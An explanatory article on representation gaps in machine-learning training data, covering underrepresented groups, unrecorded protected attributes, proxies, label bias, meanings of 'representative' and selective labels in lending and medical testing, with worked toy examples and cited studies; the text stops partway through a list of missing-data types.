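# Representation gaps in training data: missing groups, unrecorded protected attributes and the bias they cause

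## Training data, protected classes and two kinds of gap

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, which are often a poor match for the people it is later used on. A representation gap is one kind of mismatch, in which the dataset either has too few examples of some group of people (underrepresentation) or doesn't record who belongs to the group (an unrecorded attribute). Underrepresentation can make a model less accurate for the group. An unrecorded attribute hides the difference in accuracy and rules out many of the methods for reducing it. Both gaps occur in tables of loan and hospital records, medical images, photographs of faces, speech recordings and the text used to train language models.

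### How a model learns from examples

A bank that wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan can train a model on its records of past borrowers. Each record holds features, the facts that the bank knew when the person applied (income, years in the current job), and a label, the outcome that the bank wants to predict (repaid or not). The bank picks a type of model, which is a formula with adjustable numbers, and a computer tunes the numbers until the formula's outputs fit the labels in one set of records, the training set. The bank then checks the finished model on records it held back, the test set, because a model can fit its training records almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones. Suresh and Guttag (2019) describe these steps in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* and point out that the people in either set may differ from the people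 the model is later used on.

The fitting step needs a score to improve. A loss function supplies it by putting a number on each prediction, for instance 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The standard procedure then looks for the model with the lowest average loss over all n training records:

average loss = (loss on record 1 + … + loss on record n) / n

This is a sensible thing to minimise. The bank wants few mistakes over its future applicants as a whole, and if those applicants come from the same population as the training records, the average over the records is an estimate of exactly that. The trouble lies in the weights. For a group that supplies a share p of the records,

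average loss = p × (loss within the group) + (1 − p) × (loss for everyone else)

When a group's share p is 0.05, getting half its members wrong adds only 2.5 percentage points to a model's overall error rate. Suresh and Guttag, also using a 5% group as their example, point out that even a perfect random sample of the population will probably yield a model that is less reliable for that group. A dataset can therefore be representative in the sense that it matches the population and still include too few people from a small group.

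### Protected classes and protected attributes

A protected class is a group that shares a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. The protected attribute is the dataset field that records membership of the class.

Protected characteristics vary by law. For loans in the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (GovInfo) covers race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age, and also protects people whose income comes from public assistance or who have exercised their rights under consumer credit law. For US jobs, the EEOC's *Who is protected from employment discrimination?* includes disability and genetic information, leaves out marital status, and covers age only from 40 upwards. The EU's list is longer and open-ended. Its Charter of Fundamental Rights (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, *Article 21*) forbids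 discrimination on "any ground such as" race, colour, ethnic or social origin, sex, sexual orientation, age, disability, genetic features, religion or belief, political or other opinion, language, property, birth and membership of a national minority.

In American law, disparate treatment means intentionally harming someone because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule or model puts a protected class at a disproportionate and unjustified disadvantage, regardless of intent. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) gives the example of an employer who hires only people at least six feet tall to work in a stockroom. Gaps in data mostly raise questions of disparate impact, though its legal basis in American lending has weakened. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final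 Rule* (2026) reports that the federal consumer finance regulator will no longer use disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

### Ten loan applicants

In the made-up data in the table below, income separates the white applicants who repaid from those who did not, while years in the job does so for Black applicants. Real groups seldom differ this neatly, and ten rows are too few to fit a real model.

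| Applicant | Income ($000) | Years in job | District | Group | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 2 | East | White | yes |
| 2 | 55 | 8 | East | White | yes |
| 3 | 48 | 3 | East | White | yes |
| 4 | 36 | 6 | East | White | no |
| 5 | 31 | 1 | West | White | no |
| 6 | 27 | 9 | East | White | no |
| 7 | 52 | 1 | West | Black | no |
| 8 | 45 | 9 | West | Black | yes |
| 9 | 33 | 7 | West | Black | yes |
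| 10 | 28 | 2 | East | Black | no |

The first kind of gap is missing rows. If applicants 7, 9 and 10 are deleted, seven remain, one of whom is Black. A model that approves everyone with an income above $40,000 now gets all seven right. Its average loss is zero, so the fitting procedure has nothing left to improve. The seven rows also contain no sign that years in the job could matter, because those who repaid had been in their jobs about as long, on average, as those who did not.

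Now let the bank apply this cutoff to ten new applicants whose details happen to match the full table. All six decisions about white applicants are correct. Among the Black applicants, the bank approves number 7, who defaults, and turns down number 9, who would have repaid (a real bank never finds this out about the people it rejects). Researchers have several ways to express the damage, and they disagree with one another here:

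| Measure | White | Black | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 3 of 6 | 2 of 4 | no difference |
| Approval rate among those who repay | 3 of 3 | 1 of 2 | gap of 50 points |
| Accuracy | 6 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 80% on average, 50% in the worst group |

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive decisions, and the cutoff satisfies it. The cutoff would also pass the rule of thumb in US employment regulations that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate.

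The equal opportunity gap is the difference between two groups in the share of truly positive cases that the model identifies:

equal opportunity gap = P(approved | white, repays) − P(approved | Black, repays) = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

The idea comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* by Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), who wanted people who pay back their loans to have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. They objected to demographic parity because it rules out even a perfect predictor when the groups repay at different rates. It also lets a lender accept qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as the percentages accepted match. They thought this could happen by itself when the lender has little or no training data on the second group, as in the toy bank example.

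Demographic parity is still useful where the recorded outcomes can't be trusted, because it doesn't require labels. For this reason, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, recommend it for hiring, credit and criminal justice. They prefer the equal opportunity gap for medicine, where labels are reasonably accurate and the harm to avoid is a missed diagnosis. Before they altered the data, the gaps they measured on seven public datasets ranged from 0.01 between men and women on chest X-rays to 0.36 between married and unmarried people in census records.

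Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group for which it works worst, and it can be far below the average. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a standard image model to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men, the smallest of the four groups, made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures. On test pictures the model was right 94.8% of the time overall but 41.1% of the time in its worst group, even though it classified at least 99.9% of the training pictures in every group correctly.

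The toy bank could not have caught its problem beforehand by checking the model on the seven rows, because the missing rows distort the check as well as the model. The seven rows contain one Black borrower, whom the cutoff approves and who repays, so the measured equal opportunity gap is zero and the measured accuracy for Black borrowers is 100%.

They do not always spoil the model, though. The effect depends on whether the missing examples held something that the others did not. If repayment had followed income for Black applicants too, the same seven rows would have produced a good cutoff. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a picture of a cat and models that must tell whether a point lies inside its body. When the training points around one ear were missing, the models wrongly put 54% of the cat's points in that region outside the body,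 compared with under 5% for the picture overall. When the missing patch lay far from the outline, performance there differed from the rest by only about 4%.

### Missing columns, missing values and missing categories

Suppose the table includes the three applicants again but no longer has a Group column. The bank can now learn about years in the job, since every borrower is in the table, but it cannot compare the groups. If it keeps the $40,000 cutoff, it sees eight correct decisions and two mistakes, applicants 7 and 9, but has no way of knowing that both are Black. It cannot compute any of the three measures above.

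Some methods for correcting bias also can't be used when the protected attribute is unrecorded. Sagawa and colleagues propose a training method that minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, which requires a group label for every training record. Hardt and colleagues correct a model's decisions after training, which requires the joint distribution of decisions, outcomes and the protected attribute. Organisations may lack this attribute for many reasons, including legal limits on asking for it.

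Even with the column deleted, the model still has information about group, because district is a proxy, a recorded feature that partly predicts the protected attribute. Guessing "Black" for everyone in the West and "white" for everyone in the East would be right for eight applicants out of ten. This is why Hardt and colleagues call ignoring protected attributes an ineffective way to seek fairness. Proxies can also work in combination, and Ceccon and colleagues measure their joint strength by training a second model to predict the protected attribute from all the other features. The score is how often this second model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gender scored 0.93 in a widely used set of US census records, so deleting the gender column there removes little of the information about gender. Race scored 0.69 in a set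 of criminal justice records.

In many real datasets, the protected attribute is recorded for some people and missing for others. Suppose applicants 7 and 9 in the toy table leave the group question blank. The cutoff is right about the two remaining Black applicants, 8 and 10, and the measured equal opportunity gap disappears. If 8 and 10 had left it blank instead, the measured accuracy for Black applicants would be zero. Both cases have two blanks, so a completeness rate alone is a poor guide to the error.

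Race and ethnicity are often missing from health records. *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* linked the records of 5.86 million American primary care patients to census data and found race and ethnicity missing for 19.3% of them. For another 8.0%, the two sources disagreed, most often for American Indian and Alaska Native, Pacific Islander and multiracial patients. Missing and conflicting entries affected the estimated group differences for all 50 health outcomes in the study. For example, the rate of type 2 diabetes diagnoses among Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders changed by 24%. In England, about 15% of emergency care records lack a valid ethnicity, according to *Using classification and regression trees (CART) to investigate unknown ethnicity records*. Most of these contain the codes "Not Known" or "Not Stated", which count as valid when staff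 enter them, so a search for empty cells would miss them.

A column can also have a value in every row and still lack categories. Suppose that applicants 7 and 9 are Haitian immigrants and that the form has a single box for all Black applicants. The recorded accuracy of 50% for Black applicants is then an average of 0% for the two Haitian applicants and 100% for the other two. Researchers often use even coarser categories. Ceccon and colleagues compared "Caucasian" with "Other" in two of the datasets they used, so an audit of those categories could not show how a model treats any particular group within "Other".

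### Label bias and accurate records of an unequal past

A model can disadvantage a group even when its training data has no missing rows or columns. One cause is label bias, a systematic error against the group in the outcomes the model learns to predict.

The best-known case comes from American health care. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* explains that health systems used algorithms that predicted future cost to find the patients with the greatest future need for care. Black patients typically cost less because they are less likely to seek or receive care, so a Black patient could well be sicker than a white patient with the same predicted cost. Counting the Black patients in the data would not have exposed this problem. The models predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*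 notes, but cost was the wrong thing to predict. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* cites the original researchers' estimate that a better label would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra support from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The formal definition of label bias in *How to be fair?* (2024) sharpens the contrast with missing data. Label bias changes a person's label with a probability that depends only on the true label and the protected attribute, and leaves the rest of the record unchanged. The resulting errors carry over into every measure that relies on labels. If applicant 9 in the loan table is wrongly marked as a defaulter, the bank's refusal counts as a correct decision, the measured accuracy for Black applicants rises from 50% to 75%, and the equal opportunity gap falls to zero.

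More data of the same kind does not correct biased labels. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses too many women's smiles. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. A colleague has a model that seldom rates female job candidates as suitable. He also collects more records of women, but his model does not improve, because its labels are human ratings that were already biased against women.

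Accurate records of an unequal past pose a different problem, because they contain no error to correct. In 2018 women made up 5% of the chief executives of the 500 largest American companies. Even a complete and accurate dataset of those executives would lead an image search for "CEO" to return almost entirely men. Suresh and Guttag treat whether it should do so as a judgement for the people affected and others with a stake in the result, who may decide against it even when the data reflects the world perfectly. Google changed its results for that search to show a higher proportion of women.

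## What it means for a dataset to represent a group

"Representative" has several meanings, so a dataset can be representative in one sense but not in another. A statistician could call a set of photographs of American chief executives representative because its share of women matches the share among actual chief executives. The same set might contain too few women for an auditor to tell whether a face-recognition model works on them.

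The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller identified six meanings of "representative" in four papers in 1979 and 1980. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) list them in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*: an unsupported claim that the data is good, a sample free of selective forces, a miniature of the population, a typical or ideal case, coverage of the population's variety, and shorthand for a sampling method described later in the text. They then read 140 papers that introduced datasets at two AI conferences in 2021. Coverage appeared in 93 papers, the miniature in 25, and an unsupported claim in 12 (a paper could count more than once). The miniature and coverage matter most for protected classes, along with two other meanings common in machine learning, equal numbers per group and enough examples for the task.

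### A miniature of the population

According to *The First Controversy*, a history from Statistics Canada, the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer argued in 1895 that governments did not always need to count everybody. Under his "representative method", a partial count would do if it reflected the whole population in miniature. The idea is still current. GESIS, a German social science institute, defines representation bias as a failure of data to reflect the target population accurately.

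A dataset cannot be a perfect miniature of a population, because it would have to match the population on every variable and every combination of variables, including ones that nobody has measured. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a Jorge Luis Borges story about a group that tries to assemble a congress of all humanity. One delegate could stand for Uruguayans, for cattlemen or for men with red beards, and the only congress that leaves nothing out is the world itself. Whoever builds a dataset therefore has to choose which variables it should match, and a sample that matches a country's population by age and sex may still badly misrepresent disability.

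In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman applied the word "representative" to the method of sampling instead of the sample. His approach requires researchers to know each person's chance of selection, but the chances need not be equal, so they can deliberately take more people from a small group and correct for it afterwards. *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning* (2026) extends the idea to training sets. The approach is little help with scraped web pages or old hospital files, where nobody knows the chances of selection. The fallback for such data is the older idea that a representative sample is balanced on all the relevant features. *Sample representation in the social sciences* defends this idea.

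Even a good miniature can be useless for a small group. Suppose that 1% of a city's residents belong to the group, and an auditor tests a model on a proportional sample of 1,000 residents. Ten of them come from the group. If the model's true error rate for the group is 10%, the standard error (roughly, how far the estimate tends to land from the truth by chance) is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.1 × 0.9 / 10) ≈ 0.095

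or 9.5 percentage points, almost as large as the error rate itself. In about 35% of such samples the model would make no mistakes on the ten people and look perfect. In about 7% it would make three or more and look terrible. With 500 people from the group the standard error would be about 1.3 points, but a proportional sample would need 50,000 residents to include that many.

One way to handle a group with too few respondents is to drop it. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) studies whether language models can imitate the values of different groups. It started from 2,012 respondents to the World Values Survey and excluded every subgroup with fewer than 30, so a subgroup had to make up about 1.5% of the sample to be included.

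A sample can match a population's average and still be wrong about the groups within it. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) points out that artificial survey respondents can reproduce a population's mean while being wrong for every subgroup, if the errors cancel out.

### Equal numbers and minimum numbers

The auditor could instead fix the number of people from each group in advance. The table below assumes a true error rate of 10% for the small group and 5% for everyone else.

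| How the auditor picks 1,000 people | Small group | Standard error | Everyone else | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 10 | 9.5 points | 990 | 0.7 points |
| At least 100 from each | 100 | 3.0 points | 900 | 0.7 points |
| Equal numbers | 500 | 1.3 points | 500 | 1.0 points |

Equal numbers disadvantage the majority very little here. The raw average over the 1,000 people becomes misleading (about 7.5%, when the city's true rate is about 5%), but the auditor can fix that by weighting each group by its share of the population. Weighting cannot make up for missing people. Counting each of ten people fifty times makes them look like 500 people but adds no information. In *Representation in AI Evaluations*, Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023) compare this to tokenism.

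Balancing a dataset so that each group appears equally often is harder for several attributes at once. One team worked out how to balance the people in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but only for one attribute at a time. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard explain that balancing combinations of race and gender would have left too few pictures in some categories.

A dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group can also underrepresent a group whose data is more varied. Bergman and colleagues imagine a system that detects hate speech in Portuguese. If European Portuguese had ten times as many hateful expressions as Brazilian Portuguese, a good test set might need ten times as many examples from Portugal as from Brazil, even though Portugal has far fewer people.

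Coverage is a weaker requirement than the miniature because it only requires a minimum from each group. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compared a looser version of coverage with the miniature by training models to predict income from the census records of Californians, using samples of about 31,000 people. One kind of sample matched the state by age, sex and race. The other favoured people with unusual combinations of characteristics, which spreads a sample over the population's variety but doesn't guarantee a minimum from any group.

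On other Californians, the miniature gave the lower average error (0.79 against 0.83, in squared error on the logarithm of income). The coverage sample gave a smaller difference between the predictions for white people and for Native Americans, who made up 0.9% of the data (0.16 against 0.24, where 0 means no difference). It also did better on a measure that takes actual income into account. Outside California, the coverage sample gave the lower error in 41 of 50 places (the other 49 states and Puerto Rico). This evidence suggests that a miniature is better for average accuracy where the data comes from, while coverage is better for use elsewhere and often for small groups. The gain for small groups depends on whether their members stand out in the recorded features.

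### Enough examples for the task

A minimum of 30 or 100 is arbitrary until somebody says what the examples are for. For a test set, rearranging the formula above gives an answer:

n = p × (1 − p) / (standard error)²

To measure a 10% error rate with a standard error of 2 percentage points, an auditor needs 0.09 / 0.0004 = 225 people from the group. The auditor needs more if the measure uses only some of them. The equal opportunity gap, for example, uses only truly positive cases. If one person in ten has the disease that a model is meant to detect, the auditor needs about 2,250 people from the group to find 225 who have it.

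Training sets have no equally simple formula, because what a model needs from one group depends on how much it can learn from everyone else. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied a group's share of the training data from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, while holding the total number of examples fixed. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether they supplied all of the data or none of it. A skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when that source supplied none of the data. Both models had already been through an earlier round of training on a random subset of the full data, so even at 0% they had seen some examples from the group. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with any fixed quota, and the allocation that minimises error need not be an equal one.

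### Which population the data should match

Under any of these meanings, someone must first decide which population the data should represent. The natural choice is the people the model will be used on, but the data often comes from a different population.

In *Predictive Representativity*, Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025) trained five models on a standard set of skin lesion images from Austria and Australia and tested them on 165 images from Bogotá. Lighter skin outnumbered darker skin by about 20 to 1 in the training images, a ratio the researchers thought might reflect the source population. When one of the models flagged a lesion as cancerous, it was right 90% of the time for lighter skin and 48% of the time for darker skin. The researchers concluded that proportional data does not guarantee equal performance.

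The conclusion is reasonable, but this comparison is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Judging from the published figures, about a third of the lesions on darker skin were cancerous, compared with roughly three quarters or more of those on lighter skin. Where cancer is rarer, a larger share of the model's positive results will be false even if the model is equally good for both groups, and this could account for much of the gap. The share of cancers that the model caught does not depend on how common cancer is in each group. It was 79% for darker skin and 89% for lighter skin, a difference that was not statistically significant. The figure for darker skin seems to be based on only 19 cancers, so its standard error is about 9 percentage points, nearly as large as for the ten residents above.

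Data from one population may not represent another that speaks the same language. Bergman and colleagues give the example of *bicha*, which means a queue in Portugal and is a slur in Brazil. For surgical AI, *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) recommends that developers name their target population, report how far their data departs from it, and claim global representativeness only if the data supports it.

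European law also ties the choice to the intended use. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, the AI Act requires the data for high-risk systems to be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose and to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that the law does not define what is sufficient, so without further standards or guidelines, the companies that provide the systems have to decide.

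Populations also change over time. In the 1880s, American life insurers used the 1870 census, among other data, to justify paying Black customers two thirds of the standard benefit for the same premium. According to Chasalow and Levy, activists replied that death rates from the era of slavery could not represent Black Americans' future in freedom. They also argued that equal treatment was a right whatever the figures showed, and choosing a better population would not have answered that objection.

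### People who are hard to count

Groups defined by several attributes become small as attributes are added. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard divided Californians into 54 groups, using three age bands, two sexes and nine racial categories. If 1,000 people were spread evenly across these groups, each would contain 18 or 19. Adding a yes-or-no field for disability would cut that to about 9. Algorithms can search for combinations with fewer than a minimum number of people, but someone still has to decide which combinations matter. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* recommends choosing them before looking at the data, based on the decision at stake. For an energy tariff, the relevant attributes might be income, housing tenure, type of dwelling and household composition.

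A yes-or-no field would be a poor record of disability. *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018) argues that balancing training data is harder for disability than for sex, race or age because disability varies so much in form and degree. A total for "disabled people" is therefore close to meaningless for many tasks. A speech recogniser, for example, needs recordings of people with different speech impairments, and adding wheelchair users whose speech is typical would raise the total without helping. Engineers also often discard unusual records as noise. *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (2019) warns that once a system is in use, anomaly detectors may flag the people those records describe.

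Other people reject the categories they are offered. Bergman and colleagues describe a set of test videos whose makers tried to balance participants by self-reported gender, with two options. A non-binary person has to pick one or leave the question blank, so the dataset could be exactly balanced and still leave non-binary people out. More options would help some of them, but not those whose identity is fluid or who object to the classification itself. The usual American categories also fit badly in other countries, such as India.

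Other people accept the category but don't want to be in the data, since inclusion often means surveillance. Chasalow and Levy mention a 2019 workshop called "Please Don't Include Us". Disabled people have particular reason to worry, because people with distinctive data are more vulnerable to its misuse, according to *Data Representativeness in Accessibility Datasets* (2022). A group's low count may reflect a choice to stay out, and a developer who scraped more data to raise the count would override that choice.

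### Being counted, being depicted and having a say

A group can appear often in a dataset and still be harmed by how it is represented. ImageNet contained many pictures of people labelled with offensive terms, including racial slurs. Bergman and colleagues also note that American predictive policing systems over-represent African Americans, who have little power over how those systems are designed or tested.

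Having a say is a separate matter, and a group's say can decline even as the data about it improves. In 1862 an American farming magazine asked its readers to choose men of good judgement in every town to report on the local crops, and the Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. The reporters were deliberately not typical farmers. Their figures proved unreliable, and the government eventually turned to random samples. According to Chasalow and Levy, the change ended a long relationship between the department and its volunteers, and the new data served government planning more than the farmers. Bergman and colleagues call presence in test data the "bare-minimum" on a ladder of representation that leads up to community control.

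Counting a group's examples is still a necessary first check on test data. Researchers found that image models perform poorly on household objects from lower-income countries by testing the models on pictures with wider geographical coverage. Showing that a model describes a group in demeaning terms likewise requires examples that involve the group. The case for counting training examples is weaker, because some groups in the experiments by Alloula and colleagues gained nothing from a larger share of the training data, but finding out which groups those are takes test examples. Ten examples are too few for a reliable error rate, but even 500 do not show that the labels are decent or that anyone in the group agreed to be included.

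## How groups drop out of training data

A group can lose members at every step from the population to the training set, and the losses multiply. If a group makes up 10% of a population, and its records get through each of three steps half as often as everyone else's, it makes up about 1.4% of the finished dataset.

### People with no record, or a thin one

Groups first drop out of training data when no record of them is created. People without internet access post no text for a crawler to collect, people who never see a doctor have no medical records, and people who have never borrowed have no repayment history.

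The CFPB, the US federal consumer finance regulator, has estimated how many adults are missing from American credit records by comparing the number of records with the number of adults in census data (Kambara and Luce, 2025, *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*). By this estimate, a commercial scoring model could not score one adult in eight in December 2020. About 7 million adults (2.7%) had no credit record, and another 9.8% had a record with no recent activity or too little payment history.

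The sample behind the regulator's earlier estimate left out records that held only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts, so people with such records appeared to have none. The regulator had estimated that 11.0% of adults had no record in 2010, and the corrected figure is 5.8%. Most of the difference moved into the unscored category, which rose from 8.3% to 12.7%.

The original 2015 study found that low-income, Black and Hispanic borrowers were more likely to lack the data needed for a credit score, according to Marketplace's *The data problem with credit score algorithms*. The correction gives no figures by race. The pattern may well remain after the correction, but its size could have changed.

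A person can also have a credit score based on very little history, which lenders call a thin file. If a file shows four payments and one was late, the borrower may be unreliable or may have had one bad month. In a file of 200 payments, one late payment hardly matters. Stanford's business school reports that the economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found scores were about 10% less predictive for people in the bottom fifth of income. They also tried scoring models tuned to minority and low-income borrowers, but these did little better. This suggests that the problem is the limited data in the files, which lenders can't fix by choosing a better formula.

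### Sources that are easy to reach

Most developers use what Shahbazi and colleagues call "found data", which someone else gathered for another purpose. The main source of data for language models is Common Crawl, a foundation that regularly copies a large part of the public web and gives the copies away.

*The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that English was the main language of 40.6% of the pages in a July 2026 web crawl. Turkish had 1.3%, Persian 0.7% and Arabic 0.65%, although far more people speak Arabic than Turkish. *M-GATE* (2026) puts Khmer at 0.009% and Tagalog at 0.010%. Tagalog's share is low partly because English dominates the Philippine internet, so a language's share of the web is a poor measure of how many of its speakers are online.

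These proportions have probably not changed much. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) processed 96 crawls from 2013 to April 2024 and classified about 40% of the documents as English, though it used a different language identifier. Developers now separate out more of the other languages. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, compared with about 100 to 200 languages in earlier collections.

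By the counts in *Apertus* (2025), only 203 of the 1,868 languages have at least 10,000 documents. In 1,320 of them, more than half the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia, so the text shows little of how people write to each other. Russian, Mandarin, German, Spanish, Japanese and French together make up 60% of the documents.

A large amount of text in a language can also come from a narrow set of writers. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb2 and its English counterpart.

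A country's share of a web dataset is harder to measure than a language's. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, an English dataset built from a single Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019, and found that servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of a sample of its pages. India, with one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria hosted 0.03% as many. These ratios exaggerate the gap, because a Nigerian newspaper may well rent a server in the United States.

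Newer studies of image collections use the places named in captions to estimate which countries are represented. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, but in four large collections it accounted for 13.6% to 21.2% of the captions that *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) could assign to a country. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) likewise found that English-language collections overrepresented the United States, Britain and Canada and underrepresented Africa and South America. Japan came first in Japanese captions, so part of the skew comes from choosing English. The method also has errors. In one collection the top country was Iceland, which *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* says may be due to a quirk in how the data was collected or to repeated content.

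Nobody can make even this rough count for most language datasets. *AtlasNLP* (2026) could not establish which country the data represents for 74% of 13,462 dataset records. Two catalogues list no dataset for 118 of the 200 most widely spoken languages, but *Beyond Catalogue Counts* (2026) suggests that many of these gaps reflect poor documentation and that the datasets may exist.

Medical datasets draw on the patients of participating hospitals. A set of skin lesion images from Austria and Australia, for example, included few pictures of darker skin. Large genetic studies have also recruited mostly people of European ancestry.

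### Outcomes that exist only for people who were selected

A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. It has the incomes and job histories of the applicants it rejected, but no label showing whether they would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) notes that the data for testing a new decision system comes from the system that the new one is meant to improve.

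Here is a made-up bank with 100 applicants from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 80 | 40 |
| Approved and repaid | 72 | 36 |
| Rejected, outcome unknown | 20 | 60 |

Among approved borrowers the repayment rate is 90% in both groups, so the bank's records look reassuring. An auditor who wants the equal opportunity gap needs something else, the share of good borrowers who got a loan:

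share approved = repaid / (repaid + rejected applicants who would have repaid)

Nobody knows the last number. The auditor can only try out assumptions:

| Rejected applicants who would have repaid | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 points |
| Half | 87.8% | 54.5% | 33.3 points |
| 90%, like the approved | 80.0% | 40.0% | 40.0 points |
| None in A, all in B | 100.0% | 37.5% | 62.5 points |
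| All in A, none in B | 78.3% | 100.0% | −21.7 points |

Every row fits the bank's records perfectly, including the last, where group A is worse off. More applicants of the same kind would not help, because the bank would still reject some of them and learn nothing about those it rejects.

One common response, which lenders call the "known good-bad" approach, is to ignore the rejected applicants. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) warn in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* that this can be highly misleading, particularly about fairness. It is useless for assessing the bank's own decisions, because every applicant left in the data was approved. Another response, "reject inference", fills in the missing outcomes with estimates. The row that assumes 90% is the crudest version of this method.

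That assumption is hard to defend, because the bank was trying to pick the people who would repay. If it had any success, the rejected applicants are worse risks on average. A better estimate compares each rejected applicant with approved applicants who have the same income, job history and other recorded details. This works if the records contain everything that affected both the decision and repayment, which Coston and colleagues assume for their own method.

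Loan officers often know things that aren't in the file. For example, two applicants may have identical files, but one mentions that her employer is about to close, and the officer turns her down. When officers act on such information, rejected applicants would repay less often than approved ones with the same file. Prejudice has the opposite effect, because if an officer demands more of group B than of group A, the people he rejects from group B will include more good borrowers. The repayment rate among rejected applicants, which the lender can't observe, can therefore differ by group because of the discrimination that an auditor is trying to detect.

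Some rejected applicants also have no approved counterpart. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) assembled 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. Repayment outcomes existed for 53,367, or 14%. Another 180,903 applicants had a recorded credit score below 660. The lender made no loans in that range, so any repayment estimate for them is an extrapolation from people with higher scores.

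Mansouri compared three models by their average error on the 5% of cases that each predicted worst. Among approved borrowers, the model that counted each default twice in training did best. Among all applicants, on the assumption that rejected people would repay like approved people with the same recorded features, it came last, with an error of 0.813 against 0.805 and 0.733 for the other two. Nearly half of these applicants fall in the range without loans, so the ranking is fragile and I would not use it to choose a model.

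A more cautious method is to set a limit on how much rejected applicants might differ from approved ones and report the whole range of results. Mansouri limits the difference in their odds of repayment. In group B of the made-up bank, the odds of repayment among approved borrowers are 9 to 1. If the odds for rejected applicants may be up to twice as high or half as high, between 82% and 95% of them would have repaid, and the share of good borrowers approved is between 38.8% and 42.3%. This range is narrow because of the limit of 2, which the auditor had to choose. If only half of the rejected applicants would have repaid, their odds differ by a factor of 9, and the true share is 54.5%, well above the range.

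To test the method, Mansouri hid about 55% of a set of loans with known outcomes, letting the odds differ between hidden and visible loans by a factor of up to 3. Assuming no difference gave a ranking for all 120 pairs of models, but 16 were wrong. Half of the comparisons looked at the worst 5% of cases. In those 60, allowing for the factor of 3 gave 37 correct rankings and left 23 undecided.

The bank's approval rates, 80% for group A and 40% for group B, are known without any assumptions, so an auditor can measure demographic parity exactly, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes. To learn more about repayment, the bank would have to lend to some people it would normally reject.

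### Medical tests that some patients never get

Hospitals have a similar problem that is harder to see. A bank knows which outcomes are missing, but in a hospital file, a patient never tested for a disease often looks the same as one who doesn't have it.

Two groups of 1,000 patients might each include 100 people with kidney disease. If doctors order the blood test that reveals it for 80 of the sick patients in the first group but only 40 in the second, the files will record 80 cases and 40 cases. The missing data then becomes label bias, because a model trained on these files learns that the disease is half as common in the second group. An audit against the same files would confirm that result.

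Common ways of handling incomplete records can make representation gaps worse. Many analysts delete them. If a group supplies 20% of the patients, and 60% of its records are complete compared with 90% for everyone else, deletion cuts its share of the data to 14%. Others fill each blank with the average test result, which gives an untested sick patient a value close to a healthy patient's.

Whether a repair works depends on why the values are missing. Statisticians distinguish three situations:

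- Values are *missing completely at random* if the gaps have nothing to do with the patient, as when a laboratory loses a tray of samples. The hospital then has less data, but the data isn't skewed.
- Values are *missing at random* (a confusing name) if the gaps depend only on things in the record. If doctors test one group less often, and the record shows each patient's group, an analyst can correct for it by comparing patients within the group.
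- Values are *missing not at random* if, even after accounting for everything in the record, the gaps still depend on the missing value itself. Patients with the worst results might be the ones who skip the test, for example.

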